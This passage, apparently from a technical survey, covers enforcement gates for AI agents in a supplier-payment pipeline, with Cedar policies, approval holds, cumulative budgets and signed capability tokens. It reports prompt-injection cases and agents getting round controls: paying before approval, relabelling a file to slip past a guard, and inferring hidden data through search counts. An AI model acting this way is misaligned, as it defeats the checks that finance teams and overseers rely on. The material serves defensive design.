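A component called a connector then translates the call into typed objects for the actor, the action, the affected resource and the values involved. For a payment call, these are the invoice agent, the action "pay", and a payment with an amount, a supplier and an account. The connector must also add the registered account from the supplier register. The policy can check only what the connector exposes, so if the connector left out the account, no rule could protect it. Millstone and colleagues require the proxy to deny calls that the connector doesn't fully cover, unless another control governs them.

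Typed objects are easier to judge than free text because free text can express the same action in many ways. Jing's benchmark includes fifteen families of disguised commands, such as writing the path to a protected file in an unusual form. Tool responses are harder to convert into typed objects because few tools declare a response format. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers declared one.

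The rules themselves are in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. *Cedar* (2024) presents it as a way to keep authorisation rules out of application code and analyse them separately. A Cedar rule either permits or forbids an action under stated conditions. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. OBPE adds annotations for results that Cedar lacks, such as holding a call. Simplified rules for the invoice pipeline could look like this:

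```
// OWNER POLICY, written by the finance department
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource is Payment)
when { resource.account == resource.registered_account };

@transform("defer")
@approver("finance_manager")
@defer_timeout("86400")
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource is Payment)
when { resource.account == resource.registered_account
       && resource.amount >= 500 };

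// AGENT POLICY, for the invoice agent only
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource is Payment)
when { resource.amount > 10000 };
```

The rule that holds payments of €500 or more has to repeat the condition on the account. A hold in OBPE is an annotated permit, so without that condition the manager could approve payments of that size to any account.

Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation. This is harmless for a permit rule, which then grants nothing, but ignoring a forbid rule can allow a call that the rule should have blocked. Sankar and colleagues' gate denies the call if any relevant part of the policy causes an error, and Millstone and colleagues also require that a failed evaluation stop the call.

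### Deny, defer and permit

OBPE has two tiers of policy. The data policy owner, here the finance department, writes the owner policy, which limits what any agent may do. Whoever builds the invoice agent can write an agent policy that adds tighter limits. Every call starts as denied, and only an owner rule can make it eligible. After that, rules in either tier can tighten the result but not loosen it.

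The three results have an order, from most to least restrictive. If an owner rule has made the call eligible and the matching rules contribute results $g_1$ to $g_n$, the gate's decision is

$$g = \min(g_1, g_2, \dots, g_n), \qquad \text{deny} < \text{defer} < \text{permit}$$

The decision is the minimum of the rules' values, so reordering or repeating rules cannot change it. If the first matching rule decided instead, the general permit in the example would release the €4,800 before the gate reached the rule that holds it.

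| Proposed payment | Owner policy | Agent policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,800 to the account in the planted note | No permit | No restriction | Deny |
| €4,800 to supplier 17's registered account | Permit and defer | No restriction | Defer |
| €450 to the registered account | Permit | No restriction | Permit |
| €12,000 to the registered account | Permit and defer | Deny | Deny |

The gate denies the €12,000 payment without referring it to the finance manager, because deny overrides defer. If the agent's builder added a rule permitting payments to every account, the decision about the planted account would stay the same, since an agent policy can't make a call eligible. The gate here evaluates each payment separately, so enforcing a limit on total payments would require a record of earlier ones.

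Millstone and colleagues prove that an agent policy can never enlarge what the owner policy allows. The proof assumes that the proxy sees every call, that the connector translates calls correctly, and that the policies and facts stay fixed during the decision. It does not cover mistakes by the owner, so if the finance department adds a second permit rule that is too broad, the gate will enforce it.

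The executor also has to refuse any payment that the gate has not ruled on. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes an earlier gate with the same three outcomes. Its executor accepts an action only with a signed record tied to the action's digest. In Fatmi's tests, none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. Fatmi works for the company behind the system, and the tests ran on a single machine with tools built for the purpose.

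### Changing requests and filtering responses

A permitted call may still be too broad. If the agent searches for purchase orders, OBPE can add a filter for supplier 17 and limit the number of results. Millstone and colleagues call this request shaping. It is fairly safe for searches, because a narrower search returns less.

Changing a write is riskier. The proxy may drop a field only if the connector's schema specifies that omitting it leaves the stored value unchanged, and it may lower a number only if the schema specifies that lower is more restrictive. The invoice payment meets neither condition. Reducing it from €4,800 to €3,000 would leave the supplier underpaid and the books wrong, so the gate should deny or hold the payment rather than adjust it.

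When the tool returns a result, the proxy first removes records that the agent may not see, then removes fields, then masks sensitive text in the rest. The agent could look up supplier 17's payment terms without receiving the bank details of every other supplier. Removing a free-text field also keeps the model from reading any instructions planted in it. Masking depends on recognising patterns such as passwords or email addresses, so Millstone and colleagues describe it only as best effort.

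If the gate denies a call, the agent receives an error without the reason. Sankar and colleagues instead return the failed rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm. With this feedback, agents went on to properly complete 48 blocked actions, compared with 34 after a bare denial. A compromised agent could exploit such hints, as it could StateGate's list of missing items. The risk is smaller when the gate collects its own facts, because learning that the account must be in the register does not help an agent that cannot write to the register.

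### Holding a payment for approval

The gate defers the €4,800 payment to supplier 17's registered account until the finance manager decides. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, shows how an agent can bypass this kind of approval even without an attacker. A manager had approved a transfer of $43,650 when the agent found evidence that the right amount was $51,800. The agent requested a new approval, checked that it was still pending, and transferred the larger sum anyway. The manager approved it about three minutes later, but the agent received no credit because the approval had to come before the transfer.

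*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect anything. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that executes. The paper takes the second from European payment rules, which link a payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee and invalidate the code if either changes.

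The simplest way to meet the second condition is for the gate to store the complete request and, once the manager approves it, execute the stored copy, so the agent cannot send different arguments. Many agent frameworks do not work like this. Kodathala and colleagues could measure the link between approval and action in eight of the runtimes they audited, and in four of those the action could still be changed after approval. Jing's first version had a similar fault. It checked only the digest of the stated intention, so an agent could get approval for one file and swap in another before execution. Jing changed the check to cover the exact bytes that would run.

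A held request can go stale, just as a match can. If supplier 17 changes banks before the manager answers, the stored request still contains the old account. In the design in *Right to History* (2026), an approved action goes through every permission check again except the one that held it. *Distance from the Truth* (2026) proposes cancelling approval of a merchant payment if the destination account changes. A gate can combine these ideas by releasing only the stored request, and only if the current policy and register still allow it. OBPE's design also prevents approval from overriding the owner's denial, but its released prototype does not cancel a pending request when the policy changes.

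The manager's answer must come through a channel the agent cannot write to. If the agent asks for a "yes" in its own chat window, anyone who can write there, including the agent, can supply one. The question needs protection too, because a false description of the payment can deceive the manager. Kodathala and colleagues gave harmful requests to 15 language models acting as approvers. The models refused 30% of these requests when they read only the agent's description, and 98% when they read a card that trusted code had generated from the actual call. They also refused 16% of harmless requests shown on the card, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

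No people took part in these tests, so the figures don't measure how often a finance manager would notice a wrong account. The simulations do suggest that the card could fail if it includes the agent's explanation and the approver trusts it. For a simulated approver who believed the explanation whenever it appeared, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with or without the card. Removing the explanation from the card lowered this to 5%.

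If the manager never answers, the request should expire and count as denied. Otherwise someone might approve it weeks later, after the company has paid the invoice another way. In OBPE's design, a held request ends as approved, rejected or expired, and the first outcome is final. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also makes each approval single-use, like a stage receipt. Jing's system originally blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, but all of them once approvals became single-use.

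The manager can still approve a bad payment out of fatigue. Kodathala and colleagues found that none of the seven runtimes they measured limited how many approval requests an agent could raise in one run. Their own system has such limits, but flooding a simulated approver with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. A threshold of €500 may therefore protect the company less than a higher one if it sends the manager a hundred requests a day.

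### Testing OBPE with four models

Millstone and colleagues tested OBPE on mock versions of Jira, which tracks software issues, and ServiceNow, which manages requests to IT departments. They ran 3,621 trials of 71 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. In the main comparison, agents had the same six data-handling rules in the prompt, with and without OBPE. A trial counted as a trace failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change took effect.

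OBPE reduced trace failures from 57.6% to 0.2% of trials. Most scenarios had only one task, but some had up to 12 related tasks, so the researchers also compared matching tasks and gave every scenario equal weight. This showed a reduction of 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 27.7 to 54.9), which is the better estimate of the effect across different situations because a few large scenarios cannot dominate it.

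The prompt rules mainly changed the agents' final answers. Exact disclosures in those answers fell from 27.5% without the rules to 3.7% with them, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, down from 55.1%. A separate model that reviewed each answer did little better on trace failures, because it acted only after the agent had read the data or made the change.

The agent did the requested work in 60.9% of trials, down from 79.1%, as judged by another model. But the share of trials that were both safe and useful rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. With each scenario weighted equally, the rise was 21.8 points (interval 9.5 to 35.2), or 19.1 points when a second judge was used.

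Fulfilment can fall while safe completion rises, because fulfilment also counts unsafe work. If a task requires a forbidden update, the agent makes it without OBPE and the trial counts as fulfilled, but OBPE blocks the update, so fulfilment falls. If a task requires a summary of records containing secret notes, the agent can write it with or without OBPE, but only with OBPE does it avoid reading the notes, so safe completion rises and fulfilment stays the same. Roughly 57 of every 100 trials without OBPE fulfilled the request but did not count as safe completions, compared with about 2 of every 100 with OBPE.

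These figures don't measure how often the gate would obstruct ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks in which the policy should act. Only five of the 71 should have passed through unchanged. The effect on legitimate work also depends heavily on how well the policy fits the job. Sankar and colleagues tested their gate on one benchmark with a policy that granted no write permissions. The success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. On another benchmark, with policies written for its tasks, success fell only from 72.7% to 70.9%. The formal policy in that test covered only the rules that a tool gate could enforce, and the gate let through no call that the policy forbade. A model judging against the full written rules still found violations in 6.5% of conversations, compared with 9.7% without the gate.

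For a payment pipeline, the largest gap in the OBPE evaluation is its limited testing of writes. The prototype blocked every forbidden change in the main comparison, but the tests did not cover the production version's write controls or its lasting record of approvals. The prototype can hold a call without sending anything to the tool, but it cannot release the call after approval. The results are therefore more direct evidence that the system would deny the transfer to the planted account than that it would hold the legitimate €4,800 payment and make it correctly the next day. Evidence from researchers without a commercial interest in the system would also help.

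### What the agent could still work out

In four of the 1,065 trials with the full set of OBPE controls, the agent's answer contained an exact email address that the proxy had removed before it reached the model. The agent had guessed the address from a person's visible name and the organisation's usual address format. The proxy had worked as intended, but hiding a value does not help much if the agent can reconstruct it from the remaining data.

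In a separate trial, the agent learned about hidden email addresses by searching the hidden field for fragments of text. The proxy removed the addresses from the results, but the number of matching rows still showed whether each guess was right. The search for "@partner" matched two records, and the searches for "yara" and "singh" matched one each. The trace measure recorded no failure because no protected value had appeared anywhere.

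An invoice agent that may not see bank details could still work them out by searching the supplier register for one more digit each time. Forbidding all searches on hidden fields would stop this, but would also disable legitimate rules that filter records by those fields. Millstone and colleagues suggest separating the policy's conditions from the agent's, giving only approximate counts, or limiting how many such searches an agent may make. They tested none of these, and the last would require the gate to track the agent's earlier calls.

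## Gates that judge the whole sequence of actions

Suppose the finance department limits each payment to €5,000 and each day's total to €10,000. On Monday the invoice agent proposes three payments of €4,000 to registered accounts. Each is below €5,000, but together they come to €12,000. A gate that checks each payment on its own lets all three through. The finance manager may also approve all three if each request shows only one payment.

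Such a gate is stateless: its decision depends only on which agent proposes the action and what the action is. A path-dependent gate can also take into account what has already happened. Kaptein and colleagues write a path-dependent policy as a function

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \to [0,1]$$

where $A$ is the agent's identity, $P_i$ is the path (the steps the agent has completed so far, with their inputs and outputs), $s^*$ is the action it proposes next, and $\Sigma$ is shared state, meaning facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate policy $j$. The function has to be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce each decision.

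The daily limit is a simple case in which the result is always 0 or 1. *APEX* (2026), a design for payments by agents, blocks a request if the amount already spent today plus the new amount exceeds the daily budget. For the third payment, €8,000 plus €4,000 is more than €10,000, so the gate stops it. If one run of the agent requests all three payments, its path contains the first two, but if three separate runs request one each, no path contains an earlier payment and the gate can find the total only in the shared state. Either way, the gate can keep a running total instead of rereading the whole history.

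### What other controls can forbid

Kaptein and colleagues argue that none of the usual controls can enforce a rule about a sequence of actions. Their argument is conceptual and includes no experiments, and two of the three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a gate that judges whole sequences.

Prompt rules cannot enforce limits on single actions or on sequences of actions. Access control can block actions, but its decisions usually don't depend on what the agent did earlier. An agent allowed to query the customer database and send email therefore has the permissions it needs to leak the database. Guardrails in the agent's own code could track earlier steps, but nobody can audit, update or enforce them independently of the agent. An external content filter can find a social security number in an email, but it cannot detect that the agent read restricted files before writing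 it.

Human approval is the most flexible of these controls, because a person who sees the whole path can judge things that no written rule covers. But the violation may already have happened before the request arrives, and many agents will produce more requests than people can review. An attacker can also lead the agent to the approval point through steps that each look harmless. Kaptein and colleagues therefore want a policy to specify when to ask a person and what to show them.

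Access control can prevent a sequence by forbidding one of its steps. If the invoice agent cannot send email, it cannot leak bank details by email, but it also cannot ask supplier 17 about a missing delivery. A stateless control cannot allow the agent to read bank details and to send email but forbid the combination. Stage receipts already enforce one kind of path-dependent rule by requiring a match before payment. Rules that forbid an action because of something the agent did earlier are harder to enforce.

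### Confidential data followed by an external message

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, work through a case of this kind. A user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. Their gate, FORGE, records each event and what it may depend on:

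1. The agent reads the vendor's document, which the gate labels as untrusted.
2. The agent reads an internal file, which the gate labels as sensitive.
3. The agent proposes an email to the outside address.

The gate then applies one rule:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The rule denies action `a` if the action sends something outside, depends on untrusted input and depends on sensitive data. Anything that depends on a sensitive event is also labelled sensitive, so summarising the file first would not help the attacker. Because all three conditions must hold, an agent that read only the internal file and emailed it out by mistake would pass this rule. Kaptein and colleagues propose a policy that covers this case. For any external message, it returns the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has accessed, divided by the maximum possible level.

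FORGE cannot detect which parts of the context the model used, so it treats every message in the context as having influenced the output. Once the agent has read both files, the rule also blocks a harmless email asking an outside supplier for a delivery date. The company could have a separate agent run, which has never received the sensitive file, send that email.

In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, an agent whose prompt forbade leaks still sent top-secret data to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, no leak occurred under any of three policy settings, and the agent completed the legitimate task every time. Five trials with a small model are weak evidence of how often such prompts fail in general.

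### An experiment with prompts and guards

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared prompts and gates on the same tasks and found a much better result for prompts. In these tasks, a planning agent at an organisation called Alpha holds a restricted file and can delegate to a specialist at Alpha or at another organisation, Beta. The file may go to Beta only with approval or, in some scenarios, after authorised redaction.

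Using Beta's specialist earns 10 points, or 9 with approval. Staying inside Alpha earns 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, and the lower this reward, the stronger the incentive to take the forbidden route. Six subject areas, four reward levels and four types of scenario give 96 scenarios. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2) attempted each one, so every condition had 384 runs. Only the planning agent was a model. Ordinary code completed the task once the agent had chosen a capable specialist, and determined whether a violation had taken effect.

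| Condition | Rule or check | Violations | Completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No institution | None | 46 | 332 |
| Concise prompt | Brief rule about transfers | 27 | 349 |
| Constitutional prompt | Detailed rule, including that relabelling a file does not lift its restriction | 0 | 365 |
| Provenance prompt | Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Local guard | Gate that checks the file's current visible permission | 22 | 358 |
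| Provenance guard | Gate that checks the original permission and any authorised change to it | 0 | 367 |

With no institution, the violation rate rose from 0% at the lowest pressure to 20.8% at the highest. Those agents had no information about the restriction, so their 46 violations do not measure disobedience.

All 22 violations under the local guard came from one type of scenario, in which ordinary changes to a file could alter its visible permission. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 identified that the policy blocked the more valuable route, relabelled the file, which changed the visible permission to "allowed", and then gave the task to Beta. The guard applied its policy correctly, but to a permission that the agent could change. The original restriction still held, because relabelling is not an approval. The provenance guard tracked that restriction and allowed no violations in the same 96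 runs. An invoice agent could exploit a similar gap by copying the supplier register into a new spreadsheet, if new files start without a confidentiality label.

DeepSeek accounted for 18 of the 22 violations and Mistral for the other four. Abdullah X built the loophole deliberately, so the experiment measures whether models use one when it exists, not how often real systems contain one. More expensive models also used the loophole. In a smaller set of high-conflict cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed violations in 25% of its runs under the local guard.

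### Never attempting and being blocked

The constitutional prompt did as well as the provenance guard and better than the local guard. Agents given it made no forbidden attempts in the 384 runs. Three additional models also committed no violations with this prompt and completed every task. In these tasks, a clear and detailed rule was enough to prevent violations, and it avoided the extra steps that follow a blocked action.

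Under the provenance guard, agents attempted something forbidden in 51 runs. The guard blocked every attempt, and in 44 of those runs the agent then finished the task within the rules. There were no violations under the prompt either, but that result depended on what the models chose to do, whereas the guard's depended on its code and the record it consulted.

The constitutional prompt's result was also less stable than the provenance guard's. When Abdullah X reworded the tasks without changing their meaning, 1.7% of runs with the prompt ended in a violation, compared with none under the guard. The provenance prompt gave agents more information than the constitutional prompt, yet they committed seven violations with it. It would have been hard to predict from the wording alone which prompt would work better.

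No one was attacking these agents either. The constitutional prompt warned them about the relabelling loophole, and they saw no planted text arguing against the rule. In the test by Palumbo and colleagues, planted text presented the leak as part of a mandatory compliance audit, and the prompt failed every time. The two experiments used different models and prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of an attacker. But while an attacker's text can change what a model proposes, it can't change an original permission that the model can't edit.

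For both the constitutional prompt and the local guard, zero violations in 384 runs is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. But engineers can also inspect the guard's code to find out why it blocks a transfer. The comparison between the two is less informative than it looks because the agents received different information about the rule, so Abdullah X does not conclude that prompts are better than code.

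A company that finds 51 blocked attempts in its log knows that its agents are trying to break the rule and can investigate. With only a prompt, it would get no such warning before a violation took effect. Prompts and gates can also be used together, as Palumbo and colleagues did on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. When the user's request was repeated after each batch of tool results, 14.1% of attacks still succeeded. Adding their gate reduced this to 0.9%.

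### One limit for many agents

Cumulative limits matter more as the number of agents grows. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company that tolerated $250,000 of exposure a day. A price alert prompted all of them to buy at once. Gates that checked each order separately approved every purchase, and losses exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that tolerance. With 1,000 agents, losses reached 48 times the tolerance.

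A shared ledger kept every run within the tolerance. For each order, it counted a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after cancellations and refunds against the budget, and it refused any order that would exceed the budget. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders, the individual gates passed all of it, but the ledger passed only $459,000. The same approach would catch a supplier who splits one €4,800 bill into ten €480 invoices, provided the company also sets a limit per supplier. A circuit breaker that stopped all agents once losses reached the limit was less effective because it acted only after the money was gone.

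The ledger let through all the routine orders before the alert, but its safety meant that only 14% of those in the rush that followed got through. The results also depend on Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's assumptions about what companies can recover, and a ledger that underestimates losses will allow too much.

Agents that act at the same moment can defeat a cumulative limit even when the arithmetic is right. Suppose the company has paid €4,000 today and two agents each propose another €4,000. Both checks read a total of €4,000, both calculate €8,000, and both pass, so the company pays €12,000. The gate has to set the money aside when it approves the payment, and approve only if

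$$\text{paid} + \text{reserved} + \text{amount} \le \text{limit}$$

As with a stage receipt, the check and the reservation must be one indivisible operation. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested agents that shared a budget for language model calls. The agents overspent in all 30 runs when the two steps were separate, but never when the counter was properly locked.

The gate also has to handle uncertain results. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, releases a reservation only if it is certain that the action never started. If the result is unclear and no better measurement is available, it counts the maximum amount as spent. Likewise, if the connection to the bank drops, a payment gate could keep the €4,000 reserved until it is clear whether the transfer went through.

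When one agent hands work to another, the budget needs dividing too. *Concordat* (2026), a library for connecting agents, subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's, so they cannot both spend it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could hand over an allowance of minus $100 and end up with $100 more than before.

A daily limit restricts only the rate of spending. An agent could pay €10,000 just before midnight and another €10,000 just after, or pay a fraudulent supplier a little every day for a year. A limit on total spending in any 24-hour period would prevent the first, but preventing the second would also require a limit over a longer period.

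Rules about who read what need an accurate order of events, which is harder to keep than a running total. The actions of agents working in parallel have no single natural order, so Palumbo and colleagues record only which events could have influenced which others. Before each decision, FORGE waits until its record includes everything the proposed action may depend on. The record can still be incomplete if a tool starts parallel tasks that FORGE does not monitor. Kyvvu's gate shares information between agents with a delay, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents act at once. The agents must also be unable to alter the record, as with the supplier register.

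### Sequences nobody wrote down

A path-dependent gate enforces only the sequences that someone described in its policy. This is manageable for the invoice pipeline, which does the same job every day. But a general assistant may have to pay an invoice in the morning and book a hotel in the afternoon, and FORGE cannot write a new policy for each request.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a policy for each task before the agent starts. The model receives only the user's request and the tool documentation, so text planted in an invoice cannot normally reach it. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices first, pay only Acme, and pay an amount that appears in the list. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list on a web page, the system writes the rest of the policy after the agent has fetched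 the page, so anyone who can edit the page can influence the policy.

The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy left any way to carry out the attack. On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for a list of permitted tools. On a benchmark of longer tasks, where the attacks misused tools that the task itself needed, the policies ruled out 65% and the list 32% in the full test. More than four-fifths of the remaining attacks depended on meaning. For example, an agent that compiles interview feedback has to write a summary file, and rules about the order of its actions can't stop it from changing a rejection into a recommendation to hire.

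Stricter rules also block more legitimate work. In the AgentDojo test by Palumbo and colleagues, agents completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks without the gate and 62.5% with it. A simpler policy, which refused any consequential action once untrusted text had entered the context, lowered the completion rate to 33.2%. On airline customer-service tasks, however, the same gate raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%, because agents used its error messages to correct their mistakes. Tiffany and colleagues lost only one to five of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, depending on the model. Some of these failures had trivial causes, such as a policy that required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database contained "London Luxury".

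Adding more policies can cause false blocks even if each one is reasonable. Kaptein and colleagues combine the policies' results into a single score:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

Ten policies that each report a 5% chance of a violation produce a score of about 40%, which may be enough to stop the action. The formula assumes the policies are independent, although several of them may be triggered by the same feature of one email. The probabilities are not yet calibrated, and Kyvvu's gate treats them as measures of severity. A hard limit such as €10,000 a day avoids this problem, and the gate can hold the third payment for the finance manager instead of denying it.

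Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. This can reveal a limit that would stop half of Monday's invoices, but it can't show what agents will do after a refusal. In the experiment by Abdullah X, the local guard blocked at least one attempt in 32 runs, and in eight of those runs the agent later found a way to break the rule.

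## Signed capability scopes that the agent cannot change

A policy gate applies the company's general rules to every payment, but a single run of the payment stage needs permission for only one payment. The orchestrator can grant that permission in a capability scope, which states what actions an agent may take, on which resources, within what limits and for how long. The orchestrator signs the scope, and the executor refuses any request outside it.

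### Two meanings of "read-only"

"Read-only" can mean that the agent cannot edit the declaration, or that the declaration lets the agent read data without changing them. A scope can have either property without the other. A settings file in the agent's working directory might grant only read access to the purchasing database, but an agent that can write to that directory could give itself more access. The agent cannot edit the payment scope, but that scope lets it move money, which is the purpose of the payment stage. The matching stage's scope should have both properties, because the stage has no reason to change purchase orders and its agent should not be able to grant itself permission to do so.

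### A scope for one payment

Suppose supplier 17's invoice for €4,800 has a match receipt and the finance manager has approved it. The orchestrator could issue this scope:

```
{
  "scope_id":       "sc-7f3a91",
  "agent":          "invoice-agent",
  "task":           "invoice-2291",
  "action":         "pay",
  "supplier":       "17",
  "max_amount_eur": 5000,
  "max_uses":       1,
  "issued_at":      "2026-10-07T10:00:00Z",
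  "expires_at":     "2026-10-07T10:10:00Z",
  "executor":       "bank-executor",
  "policy_version": "payments-12"
}
```

Several of these fields resemble those that *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026) proposes for a signed "envelope" of an agent's permissions. The scope names the supplier but not the bank account. The executor looks up the account in the supplier register, so the agent has no field in which to enter the account from the planted note. The ceiling is €200 above the invoice, so an agent that misread the amount could overpay by up to €200. A ceiling of €4,800 would prevent this.

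Before signing the scope, the orchestrator must turn it into bytes. JSON, the format in this example, allows the same fields in any order and with any spacing. Each arrangement produces different bytes, so a signature on one would fail on another. Canonical encoding solves this by giving each scope only one written form. Michalak uses a published scheme for JSON, then signs the result with Ed25519, a public-key signature algorithm.

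When a payment request arrives, the executor works through these steps:

1. It encodes the scope canonically and verifies the signature.
2. It checks that the scope names this executor, has not expired and refers to the current policy version.
3. It compares the agent, task, action, supplier and amount with the request, taking the agent's identity from the authenticated connection.
4. In one indivisible step, it checks that nobody has used `sc-7f3a91` before and marks it as used.
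5. It sends the payment.

The executor should also reject duplicate and unknown fields. If the orchestrator pasted an invoice number into the JSON without escaping it, text in the invoice could add a second ceiling before signing. The checking code might then read one ceiling and the payment code the other. An unknown field might be a restriction that an older executor does not support, so ignoring it could widen the agent's authority.

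Signing a scope does not enforce it. An agent with its own bank password can still pay without presenting a scope, and a limit in the scope has no effect if the executor verifies the signature but never checks the limit. Michalak acknowledges a similar gap when a gateway covers only tools that use the Model Context Protocol, because shell commands and direct calls to other services bypass it. For payments, his draft suggests that the payment system require a signed receipt from the gateway.

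### Who can forge a signature

The orchestrator can protect a scope with a hash-based message authentication code (HMAC) or a public-key signature. An HMAC is a short code computed from a message and a secret key, which the orchestrator and executor share. The executor verifies the code by repeating the computation with the same key. With a public-key signature, the orchestrator signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

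Anyone who can verify an HMAC can also create one, because both use the same key. If the company gave the key to an auditor, the auditor could issue new payment scopes. A public key cannot create signatures, so the company can give it to auditors and every executor without letting them issue scopes.

An HMAC may still be good enough between the orchestrator and the bank executor. A compromised executor could forge scopes, but it already has the bank credentials and can pay without one. Each executor needs its own key, however. If the program that searches purchase orders had the bank executor's key, an attacker who took over that program could forge a payment scope that the bank executor would accept. An HMAC also cannot prove which side issued a scope, since both hold the key.

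The executor must also know whose key to use. One passage in Michalak's draft has the gateway verify an envelope with the agent's registered key, but another contradicts this and has it use the key of the organisation that authorised the agent. Only the organisation's key is safe, because an agent could otherwise write its own scope and sign it validly. With either kind of signature, anyone who steals the signing key can issue any scope.

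### Adding limits to a macaroon

An agent may need to pass part of its authority to another agent. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) describe a token that its holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. They designed it for web services as a more flexible alternative to cookies. An agent holding such a token could pass on a restricted version without asking the orchestrator for a new scope each time, which would be slower and require the orchestrator to be available.

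A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The issuer has a secret root key $K$ for the identifier $id$. With two caveats $c_1$ and $c_2$, it computes

$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, id), \qquad s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0, c_1), \qquad s_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_1, c_2)$$

Each signature is the key for the next one. The finished macaroon contains $id$, $c_1$, $c_2$ and only the last signature, $s_2$.

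Suppose $c_1$ is "supplier = 17" and $c_2$ is "amount ≤ €5,000". The invoice agent wants a helper to make the payment but to pay no more than €4,800. It computes

$$s_3 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_2, \text{“amount ≤ €4,800”})$$

and gives the helper the three caveats with $s_3$. The executor knows $K$, so it can recompute the whole chain, compare the result with $s_3$ and check that every caveat holds.

The helper cannot remove the new caveat. A macaroon without it would need the signature $s_2$, and the helper has only $s_3$. Recovering $s_2$ from $s_3$ would mean finding an HMAC's key from its output, which is infeasible for a secure HMAC. Changing €4,800 to €48,000 fails for the same reason. The helper could add "amount ≤ €48,000" as a fourth caveat, but the lower limits would still apply. Similarly, the earliest expiry time counts, as Madden (2024) notes in a presentation also titled *Macaroons*.

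Attenuation means passing on a capability with restrictions added and none removed. In *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, López-Alt (2013) studied the macaroon construction formally, and Birgisson and colleagues report that she proved three versions secure. The proofs also showed that one kind of caveat needs authenticated encryption, which both hides the contents and detects tampering.

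Attenuation restricts only the copy that someone passes on. The invoice agent still has $s_2$, so it can pay up to €5,000. The orchestrator must therefore add every limit meant for the agent before handing over the macaroon. If a prompt instead told the agent to restrict its own token, the agent could ignore that instruction.

A caveat can also require proof from a third party, such as a recent approval from the finance department's approval service. To add this caveat, the orchestrator generates a new key and puts two encrypted copies in the caveat, one for the approval service and one for the executor. After the manager approves, the service uses the key to create a second macaroon, called a discharge, which can have its own short expiry time. The executor decrypts its copy of the key and uses it to verify the discharge.

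If the agent sent a discharge to the wrong service, that service might present it with another macaroon that requires the same proof. Birgisson and colleagues prevent this by having the client bind the discharge to the main macaroon before sending both, for example by hashing their signatures together.

### Authority along a delegation chain

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, applies attenuation to whole chains of agents. The architecture records everyone through whom authority has passed, from the original person or system to the agent now acting. If $K_i$ is the set of capabilities at link $i$, the last agent's effective authority is

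$$K^* = \bigcap_{i=0}^{n} K_i$$

after removing any capabilities that have expired. An action is possible only if every link in the chain still has the authority for it.

| Link | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Pay supplier 17, pay supplier 23, read orders, edit register |
| Invoice agent | Pay supplier 17, read orders |
| Helper | Pay supplier 17, edit register |
| Intersection | Pay supplier 17 |

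Tallam's scheme would reject this chain when the invoice agent tried to create the helper, because it also requires each set to be a subset of the one before. The helper's set includes editing the register, which the invoice agent's set does not. If every delegation obeys this rule, the intersection of all the sets is the last one.

The intersection still matters for time limits. Tallam requires a delegated capability to last no longer than the original, but compares their durations rather than their expiry times. Suppose the invoice agent receives ten minutes of authority at 10:00 and gives the helper ten minutes at 10:05. The helper's grant would run until 10:15, but the invoice agent's capability expires at 10:10 and drops out of the intersection, so the helper can no longer pay.

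To compute the intersection, the program has to compare what the capabilities allow. Tallam defines a capability as a resource, an operation, a set of constraints and a lifetime, so permission to pay supplier 17 up to €5,000 and permission to pay the same supplier up to €1,000 are different capabilities. If one set held only the first and the other held only the second, their literal intersection would be empty. Comparing the payments that each capability allows gives the expected limit of €1,000.

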